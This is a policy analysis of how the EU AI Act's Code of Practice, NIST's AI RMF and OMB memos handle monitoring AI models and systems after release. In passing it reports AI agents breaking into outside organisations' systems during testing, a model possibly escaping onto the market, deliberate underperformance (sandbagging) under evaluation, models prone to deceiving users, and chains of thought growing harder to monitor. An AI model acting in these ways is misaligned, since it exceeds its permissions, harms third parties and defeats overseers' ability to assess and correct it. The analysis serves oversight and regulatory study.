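Signing the Code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. A provider that signs can point to the Code's measures to show compliance, though this evidence is helpful rather than conclusive, as the Code's opening objectives state. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, under Article 55(2) as reproduced by activeMind.legal. Following a harmonised standard would put a provider in a stronger position, as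 it does under the high-risk rules.

Signatories to the Code of Practice have promised to report certain incidents within two days, while other providers need only meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" and could argue that a week was fast enough. Since the legal duty comes from the Act, a signatory that misses a deadline in the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it would need to show in some other way that it met Article 55.

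### What signatories must monitor

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring. Signatories must gather evidence on whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether they need to update their Model Report, the safety document they give the AI Office when they release a model. The evidence must concern the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools, permissions and setting allow it to do) or effects. Benchmarks measure capabilities well but are much worse at measuring effects.

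The Code lists eleven example methods, which signatories must consider but need not all use. One is public leaderboards and community evaluations. Most of the others involve learning from use: collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying rewards for reported flaws, searching malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing logged inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Developers can also monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as a hidden chain of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers).

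Measure 3.5 also covers systems directly in one case, when a signatory puts its model into its own products. The signatory must then monitor the model as part of those products. For OpenAI, that would mean monitoring a model inside ChatGPT as well as testing the model on its own.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

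Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for supporting and monitoring risk management. The Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if, among other things, it gives the job to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or product development. The abstract of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification.

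All of this monitoring serves the assessment of systemic risk, which considerably limits its scope. The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources. But if a faulty update made the housing assistant less accurate, the Code would require the model's developer to pursue the fault only if it contributed to a systemic risk. A signatory could monitor thoroughly for weapons-related misuse without having any process for noticing that its model had become worse at housing law.

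### Events that reopen the risk assessment

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. They can define these points by, for example, elapsed time, how many people have access or what tools the model can use. They must also carry out a full assessment, which takes much more work, before release and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. In a full assessment, they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatories add safeguards and repeat the process.

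The main test in Measure 7.6 is whether the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for treating the risks as acceptable. Examples include further training, additional tools, more computing power when the model answers, and material changes in how people use the model or build it into systems. A serious incident or near miss can also count, even if it involved someone else's similar model. Measure 7.2 makes the test more specific by requiring each signatory to write down, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

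The Code names both new tools and new integrations, which are system-level changes. It also uses "model" more broadly than usual. Under its glossary, one model may have many versions, including versions with access to different tools. A change can therefore affect "the model" under the Code while the weights stay the same.

Suppose the developer of the housing assistant's model decides to add a tool that lets it run commands on customers' computers. This change is deliberate, so if it triggers an update, the developer must complete the full assessment and the new report before releasing the tool, then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of confirming it. If the housing supplier writes the same tool itself, the danger may be identical, but the developer has to act only after it becomes aware of the new integration, and then within "a reasonable amount of time".

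| System-level change | What the Code requires of the model's developer |
|---|---|
| The developer gives the model a new tool | A full assessment before release, if the change materially undermines the earlier justification |
| The developer lets the model use more computing power per answer | The same |
| Another firm builds the model into a new kind of product | A full assessment within a reasonable time, if the developer knows of the product and the same test is met |
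| The developer rewrites the system prompt in its own assistant | Monitoring of the model inside the assistant; the Model Report must contain the prompt, but an edit is not a listed trigger |
| A hosting company changes the inference engine | Nothing specific |
| The housing supplier rebuilds its index of regulations | Normally nothing |
| Applicants, caseworkers' habits or rents change | Normally nothing |

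The inference engine is a borderline case. Pape and colleagues found that the choice of engine can affect how well a model's safeguards hold. Measure 7.6 would apply if a change of engine weakened the safeguards enough to undermine the developer's justification, but someone would first have to compare the safeguards under both engines and tell the developer. The last two rows are the responsibility of the housing supplier under Article 72 and the city under Article 26, once those duties take practical effect.

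Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which might catch changes that build up slowly. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. These conditions don't explicitly include changes in who uses the model or what they use it for, so a developer that reads "affordances" narrowly could skip the update even if the model's users had changed completely.

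### Tests that allow for scaffolds and realistic use

A model tested with bare questions may look much less capable than the same model with a good scaffold. Appendix 3.2 of the Code addresses this through "model elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can do. Evaluators adjust the model's computing time, scaffold, tools and prompts, and may train it further. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it is being tested.

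The appendix requires that evaluators, at a minimum, match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study and the context in which the signatory expects the model to be used, for example by supplying an equivalent scaffold and tools. To work out that context, the signatory looks at integrations it has planned or considered, and at those it knows of for similar models unless it can rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way.

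This largely follows the advice in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* to treat the scaffold as part of what an evaluator tests. But the tests mostly look for the most dangerous thing that a well-equipped person could do with the model. A supplier worried about everyday quality needs different information, because an evaluator who tunes prompts and tools to get the best out of a model may work around the faults that ordinary users run into. The test results can then stay the same while the live product gets worse.

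Signatories have to report how they elicited the model, how they scored each test, and how the scores compare across versions and settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should therefore know much more about how a score was produced than readers of most published results do.

Benchmark scores matter most in Appendix 2.2, which exempts a signatory from independent outside evaluation and six-monthly updates if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed an assessment. The model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to materialise, and know of no difference in design, affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Benchmark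 scores alone would miss every system-level change, but these two further conditions require the signatory to consider a new tool even if the scores are equal.

### Information from downstream firms, and incident reports

When other firms build products on a model, its developer depends heavily on what those firms choose to disclose. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell downstream firms and users how to report serious incidents. A recital mentions information-sharing agreements but does not require them. The Code does not require the housing supplier to tell the developer that it has connected the model to the city's income database.

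A developer that serves its model through its own computers can analyse the traffic, but one that publishes the weights for download may not know who runs the model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. They can use it to report problems directly to the regulator, but they have to notice the problems first.

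Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the weights, by people or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
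| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines largely match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, apart from the separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

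The final report must include a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. In the housing case, the inputs would include the system prompt, the retrieved regulations and any tool results, so a thorough analysis would have to look beyond the model's weights and would probably need the housing supplier's records too. The Code states that such information is often scattered and may have been overwritten before the signatory learns of the incident. Signatories are therefore expected to track relevant information in advance and keep it for at least five years, but the Code doesn't specify which versions of prompts or software to log.

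act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* examines the template that the Commission has published for these reports. The law firm notes that one would expect a clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, given that the Code requires all three.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can fine a company just for refusing an information request. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission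 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Digital Omnibus did not delay these powers. Staffing may be a bigger constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

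The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, while certain developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The requests were of the mildest kind; if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company can be fined if it ignores that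 too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced more specific questions, after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) writes that the AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for further details, which Uuk lists as the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

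The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Under Measure 7.5 of the Code, a Model Report should disclose changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. A signatory that noticed such a change and considered it material should already have told the AI Office.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. It also reports that an unnamed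 Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The texts give the Commission some support. Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks from a model's development, and under the Code, signatories should manage risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't narrow an exemption in the Act, and Article 55 could mean only that a provider must consider how it developed a model it has since released. The exemption looks weakest where a company is testing a model that is already on sale.

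### Two criticisms and the Code's answers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on checks before release and on disclosure by providers, and that neither works well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They say the Act assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries at release, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. They also note that many agents are not high-risk systems. Article 72 doesn't apply to those agents, so the only monitoring duties under the Act may be those for the underlying model.

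Their opening example shows that a system's results in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in its own office, where it lost money. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", the results there improved substantially. The same system then went to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where journalists got it to give away a games console and order live fish, and it lost more than $1,000.

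Samwald and colleagues provide a good answer to the criticism that the rules stop at release. Measure 1.2 requires assessment throughout the model's life, Measure 3.5 requires monitoring of use, and Measure 7.6 treats new tools and integrations as possible reasons to repeat the assessment. The Code also lists the degree of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems among the sources of risk. These provisions allow for changing risks, but they would hardly have helped with the vending machine, because a badly run shop is not a systemic risk. A firm that deployed the same agent with somebody else's model would also have no duties under the Code.

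The Code does less to address the complaint that regulators have only intermittent oversight. The AI Office receives reports on release, after an update and after a serious incident, and the developer writes all of them. The Office can now ask questions and test models itself, but it has no continuous view of what happens in use. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about a related weakness. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The problem of divided responsibility also remains largely unsolved, because a developer must describe only the integrations it knows about.

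The other criticism concerns methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) don't treat monitoring as a separate stage, to keep their review manageable, but several of the problems they list affect it directly. A developer can't monitor for misuse it hasn't thought of, and they describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for the most advanced systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompts, tools and interactions with other software. They also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that developers document intended uses and limitations inconsistently.

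Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, which requires much of what the review finds missing. Under Measure 2.2, signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk, and under Measure 7.3 they must explain their assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems. The AI Office can then compare these written assumptions with later evidence.

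In many places the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" techniques, but where the state of the art is poor, a signatory can comply in full and still miss the integration that matters. The Code's main remedy is Measure 7.6, under which a material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to reassess a model already on the market.

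## The NIST framework and its 2026 report on monitoring

The AI Act's monitoring requirements depend on how the Act classifies a system or model. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) makes no such distinction and is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so a firm could apply it to a spam filter as well as to the housing assistant. Using the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can adopt only some parts of it.

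The framework is mainly about AI systems, with the model as one component. NIST calls these systems "socio-technical" because human behaviour and social conditions affect how they work. Risks can come from who operates a system, how people use it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the setting in which it runs.

### The four functions

The core of the framework is a list of 72 recommended outcomes, called subcategories, grouped under four functions: GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. GOVERN covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, its inventory of AI systems and the people responsible for them. The other three apply to individual systems. Under MAP, the organisation describes a system's purpose, users, components and setting, and the people it might help or harm. This should give it enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under MEASURE,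 it chooses ways to test for the risks it has identified, and uses them before release and regularly afterwards. Under MANAGE, it decides which risks to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept, and plans its response to failures.

In the housing case, the city would use GOVERN to put a named official in charge of the assistant. Under MAP, it would record that caseworkers rely on the assistant for claims with irregular earnings, and that the answers depend on an index of regulations. Under MEASURE, it would compare a sample of answers with the current rules, and under MANAGE, it would decide in advance who can switch the assistant off. NIST recommends continuing to apply MAP as the context changes, so the city would have a reason to describe the system again if it opened the assistant to applicants.

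### The subcategories on monitoring

Fourteen subcategories deal most directly with monitoring a system in use or acting on the results.

| Subcategory | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | "Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process", with clear roles, "including determining the frequency of periodic review" |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The functionality and behaviour of the system and its components "are monitored when in production" |
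| MEASURE 3.1 | Methods, staff and documentation for tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", using factors such as "intended and actual performance in deployed contexts" |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Ways to track risks that current techniques can't easily assess, "or where metrics are not yet available" |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities "to report problems and appeal system outcomes", with the results feeding into evaluation |
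| MEASURE 4.1 | Measurement methods that "are connected to deployment context(s)" and draw on advice from domain experts and users |
| MEASURE 4.2 | Expert input on the results, to check "whether the system is performing consistently as intended" |
| MEASURE 4.3 | A record of measurable improvements or declines, based on consultation and "field data about context-relevant risks" |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use" |
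| MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of "AI risks and benefits from third-party resources", with documented controls |
| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of the pre-trained models used in development, as part of the system's regular maintenance |
| MANAGE 4.1 | "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans" that cover user input, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management |
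| MANAGE 4.2 | "Measurable activities for continual improvements", built into system updates |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors to those concerned, "including affected communities", and a documented process for tracking and recovering from them |

Only MANAGE 3.2 mentions models, and it treats them as one part of the system to maintain. Together, the others could cover most of the system-level changes in the housing case. A rebuilt index of regulations is a change to a component (MEASURE 2.4), and a rewritten system prompt should go through change management (MANAGE 4.1). If the hosting company switches inference engines, the supplier should be monitoring it as a third-party resource (MANAGE 3.1). Applicants whom the office wrongly refuses should be able to appeal, and the supplier or city should use those appeals when evaluating the system (MEASURE 3.3).

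This coverage depends on how well the organisation has described its system. MEASURE 2.4 refers to the system and its components "as identified in the MAP function", so if nobody listed the index as a component, a team could follow the subcategory literally and never check the index. MEASURE 3.1 partly makes up for this by including unanticipated risks. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, gives more specific suggestions, including monitoring third-party tools and components reused from other settings, and comparing the system's performance before and after deployment.

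The subcategories also don't specify who should do the work. MEASURE 2.4, for example, doesn't assign monitoring to the developer, the host or the customer. NIST states elsewhere that all parties should manage the risks of the systems they develop, deploy or use. It also warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation using its product, and may not disclose how. The AI Act at least gives the provider and the deployer separate legal duties. Under the framework, the city and its supplier would have to divide the work themselves, and each could reasonably assume the other was checking the index.

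### Decisions left to the organisation

The framework contains no accuracy threshold, no interval between checks and no penalty for ignoring it. GOVERN 1.5 comes closest to a schedule, but it recommends that organisations choose the frequency themselves. MANAGE 2.4 recommends being able to switch off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, but each organisation has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. NIST says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that its actions "do not constitute a checklist".

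This flexibility is reasonable, because a single accuracy threshold would make little sense for both a spam filter and a tool that helps decide who gets rent support. But it also lets a supplier run one benchmark a month, review the results once a year and describe the arrangement as consistent with the framework. The main safeguard is MEASURE 1.1, which recommends documenting any risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. A supplier that followed it would have to record that its benchmark did not test the index, the filter or the caseworkers' habits.

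Outsiders have no official way to judge how well an organisation follows the framework. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolving AI Risk Management* that NIST did not intend the framework to show how closely an organisation follows its recommended practices. They propose a questionnaire of 60 statements about concrete activities, such as regularly evaluating and documenting security problems. They also cite earlier research on large companies in 2022, which found that 76% had made commitments on AI ethics, employed staff for it or promoted their ideas on it, while only 2% kept a log of incidents. Those figures predate the framework, and practice may have improved since, but they show that a public commitment can reveal little about monitoring.

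### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the four functions to AI that produces text, images and other content. It suggests actions under many of the subcategories, and these are more concrete than the framework itself.

The profile recommends that organisations keep evaluating a system's risky capabilities and the robustness of its safeguards, using both internal and external evaluators. They should set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release, though the profile doesn't give figures. They should also assign responsibility for monitoring incidents, review their response to each one, and keep a history of their tests. For suppliers, the profile recommends continuous monitoring and alerts, and a risk assessment designed partly to detect "anomalies and unauthorized changes".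 A host that switched inference engines would probably be acting within its contract, so a search for unauthorised changes could miss the switch.

The records the profile recommends would also leave out much of what an investigator needs after a system-level change. The profile says an entry in the inventory of AI systems should include the underlying models, their versions and how the organisation accesses them. The list doesn't mention system prompts, retrieval indexes or inference engines, so an entry could stay accurate while these changed. The suggested minimum for an incident report includes the system's identifier, the date, a description and the people affected, but not the configuration that was running. Yet NIST recognises in the same document that generative systems often combine many third-party components, which makes it hard to trace a problem to any one of them.

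These omissions partly reflect how NIST developed the profile. Its public working group focused on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed). Monitoring during use was not one of the four topics, and NIST planned to add more actions in later versions.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A government, court or customer can give legal weight to practices that NIST only recommends. Federal agencies also have their own binding rules. The current ones are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency must follow the memo whether or not it uses the NIST framework, but the two overlap considerably.

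The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and jobs. A federal version of the housing assistant would probably qualify. Agencies must design their monitoring of these uses to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and "changes to the context of use or associated data". A monthly test of the model alone would not meet that requirement.

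The memo defines a "significant modification" more broadly than the AI Act defines a substantial one. The Act counts only changes to the system, while OMB also includes updates to "the conditions or context in which it is used" if they make earlier evaluations misleading. Opening the assistant to applicants could therefore count even if the software stayed the same. It is less clear whether agencies must plan for reassessment after such a change, because the memo's section on impact assessments refers to significant modifications "to an underlying AI system".

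Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, temporary pilots and national security systems are exempt. The memo covers only functions that implement or rely on AI, not the whole information system around them, so an agency might argue that the database an assistant searches is outside its scope. The reference to "associated data" would count against that argument.

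Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that the Trump administration's memo, which replaced one issued under President Biden, still requires agencies to continuously monitor the performance of high-impact AI.

Some state laws refer to NIST's documents. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation itself and otherwise followed the NIST framework or a comparable one. The state postponed the Act in 2025, and the 2024 wording may not be current. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as passed in 2025, protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Both provisions give companies a reason to monitor their systems, because a company has to find the violation to use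 the defence.

A contract can create obligations where no statute does. The NIST profile recommends clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes, and service agreements that specify quality standards. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that OMB encourages agencies to track the performance of the AI they buy, and that a companion memo, M-25-22, covers how they should acquire it. A promise to "follow the NIST AI RMF" would be hard to enforce because the framework leaves so much to its users. A city would be better protected by a clause that set an error rate and a testing interval, and required notice before the supplier changed the prompt, the index or the engine.

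### The revision of version 1.0

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that version 1.0 "is being revised", but NIST has not released a new version and still offers 1.0 for download. The page also announces a concept note, released on 7 April 2026, for a profile to guide operators of critical infrastructure. When NIST published version 1.0, it expected to formally review the framework with outside input no later than 2028.

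Part of the revision stems from a White House instruction. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, a web page that reproduces the framework's opening, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the fourteen subcategories on monitoring mentions these subjects, so the deletions need not change them, though NIST could change them for other reasons. The deletions are more likely to affect other parts of the framework, such as GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact.

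### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, describes the gaps in knowledge, practical barriers and unsettled questions that people face when they monitor AI systems. It does not add requirements to the framework. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the report's release on 9 March 2026, describes the monitoring of AI as "a vast and fragmented space".

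The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, gathered evidence from three online workshops, held in April and May 2025, and from 87 papers published up to June 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people, including model hosts, developers, evaluators and firms that deploy AI. The center drafted six categories of monitoring from an initial set of papers, partly with the help of three language models, and revised them after feedback from participants. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops into these categories.

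| Category | What it measures | An example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of answers that match current income limits |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality and transparency of its outputs | How often caseworkers check an answer |
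| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to plant instructions in uploaded documents |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and other rules | Whether the office keeps the logs that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | Whether a bias in the answers shuts one group out of support |

Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of the material than the other categories, but this doesn't prove that organisations neglect them. Software firms have monitored speed and outages for decades, so participants may have had less to complain about. The researchers also found papers by following citations from a few known works, so the counts partly depend on which works they started with.

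The operational category has a more serious problem for detecting system-level changes. The report defines it in terms of consistent service, and its sample quotation concerns speed and downtime. If a new inference engine runs quickly and never fails but makes the assistant less accurate, operational monitoring may not detect the loss. Accuracy belongs under functionality, which a different team may be measuring with a test of the bare model. The categories allow for overlap, but an organisation that assigned one team to each could easily miss this fault.

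Functionality monitoring also requires something to compare results with. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. They also complained of missing ground truth. Without it, a city could set a threshold of 5% wrong answers but could not tell when the assistant crossed it.

Fragmented logs make it harder to find the cause of a fault, and the report explains why collecting them in one place may not be enough. In a system of many agents running on different machines, messages take time to arrive, so no observer can record the state of every agent at the same instant. Even with a full set of logs, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what information each part of the system had when it acted.

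Many other complaints concerned parts of the system that an organisation doesn't control. Vendors frequently add features to products already in use, and participants found it hard to keep up and to check the features before employees started using them. They also had little idea what outside applications did with their data. In some workplaces, employees used AI services through personal accounts, so their employer could not monitor that use.

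Human factors produced the widest range of challenges in the report, and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underexplored the subject. Participants wanted to know how using an AI system changes people's behaviour over time, and thought that organisations made too little use of the usage data they already collect. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data is easiest to get. For example, a firm may rely on benchmark scores because it can run a benchmark overnight, while studying how caseworkers use the answers might take months.

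The report leaves basic questions open. Participants asked who should monitor a system, who should fix the problems, and how to avoid leaving users to do the checking. They also had not settled how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Some wondered whether a date or an event should trigger a new evaluation. An event seems the better trigger for system-level changes, because a new index can cause errors the day after a scheduled test. But drift has no single event to trigger a check, so a monitoring plan would need scheduled evaluations too. Some organisations also had no clear plan for responding to an anomaly.

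Rao and colleagues limited the report to the AI system "and immediate interacting components", and excluded societal indicators and broader economic trends. For the housing assistant, this scope would cover its index, its tools and probably its interaction with caseworkers, but not whether rising rents had made the city's payments inadequate. The category of large-scale impacts stays within this scope because it concerns properties of the AI system that have wide effects.

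### A stress test with a simulated lender

Although the framework is about systems, organisations that apply it may still govern only the model. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined this problem in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* by simulating employees of a consumer lender. They gave the language model GPT-5.5 the NIST framework and asked it to respond as a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the employee responsible for the AI system.

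Each simulated employee dealt with either a conventional underwriting model, which assesses the risk of a loan, or an underwriting "copilot", a language model that assists the people who decide on loans. The employee also had one of three problems to solve: a borderline rejection with weak reasons, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, or staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and come to rely too heavily on the tool. GPT-5.5 responded five times to each of the 24 combinations of employee, tool and problem, and a language model scored the 120 responses against a fixed rubric.

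One measure, "structural fit", is relevant to the difference between watching a model and watching a system. A response received full marks on this measure if the tool had a stable purpose, its actual use stayed connected to that purpose and to the criteria for judging it, and the lender could see and correct the risks from within the boundary it governed. The rubric also separated "governance value", such as getting a warning to somebody with authority to act, from a plausible reduction in risk.

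| Responses that met the full standard | Underwriting model | Underwriting copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Structural fit | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to what the lender can control in each tool. The underwriting model produces scores, and the lender can set cut-offs, test for drift and count how often staff override a result. The copilot can affect which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter justifies a decision. The underwriter might stop thinking independently even if every sentence the copilot writes is accurate, and checking its outputs would not reveal that. Of the 20 responses about workflow drift around the copilot, 16 achieved full structural fit but none earned full marks for reducing risk. The simulated employees could describe the problem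 but had no convincing way to correct it.

Authority also made a large difference. All 30 responses from the senior executive produced governance value, compared with 3 of 30 from the employee responsible for the system. In a real firm, that employee would be closer to daily use and more likely to notice a problem early, but might lack the power to pause the tool or redesign the work around it.

This is weak evidence about real lenders because no human employees took part. One language model wrote the answers and a language model graded them, so the perfect score of 60 out of 60 may partly reflect a shared assumption that conventional models are easy to govern. The statistical tests describe patterns in the generated answers, and Simons and Broniatowski limit their conclusions accordingly. They also studied only one industry. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits what practitioners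 told NIST about how little they understood how people use AI.

Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's guidance connect each monitoring activity to a decision, a person who can interpret the evidence and someone with authority to act. In the housing office, a count of how often caseworkers check the assistant's answers would be useful only if it reached an official who could change the caseworkers' workload or suspend the assistant.

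## The arguments for watching the model and for watching the system

An organisation with a limited monitoring budget has to choose how to spend it. The housing supplier could pay for frequent tests of the model, or for someone to interview caseworkers and follow up with the families whose claims the city refused. Researchers and policy analysts have argued for both approaches, mostly in debates about regulation, but many of their arguments also apply to monitoring.

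### The case for the model

Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and count five to ten US firms that do it. Far more firms build products on those models, so a regulator with a small staff can oversee more of the industry by watching the developers. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can find these developers by tracking their use of computing resources. Regulators can also roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to train it, though Caputo sees growing evidence that the training approach those predictions rely on is coming to an end.

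Some dangers also come from training itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose regulation based mainly on models, but they accept that training may make a model prone to deceiving people, and that its users would have little ability to detect this. A rule that relies on users to monitor the model makes little sense if the model is deceiving them. A flaw in the weights can reach every product built on the model, so a single update by the developer could correct many products at once. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, adds that general-purpose frontier systems will often be the first to develop dangerous capabilities. Testing those models can therefore give early warning.

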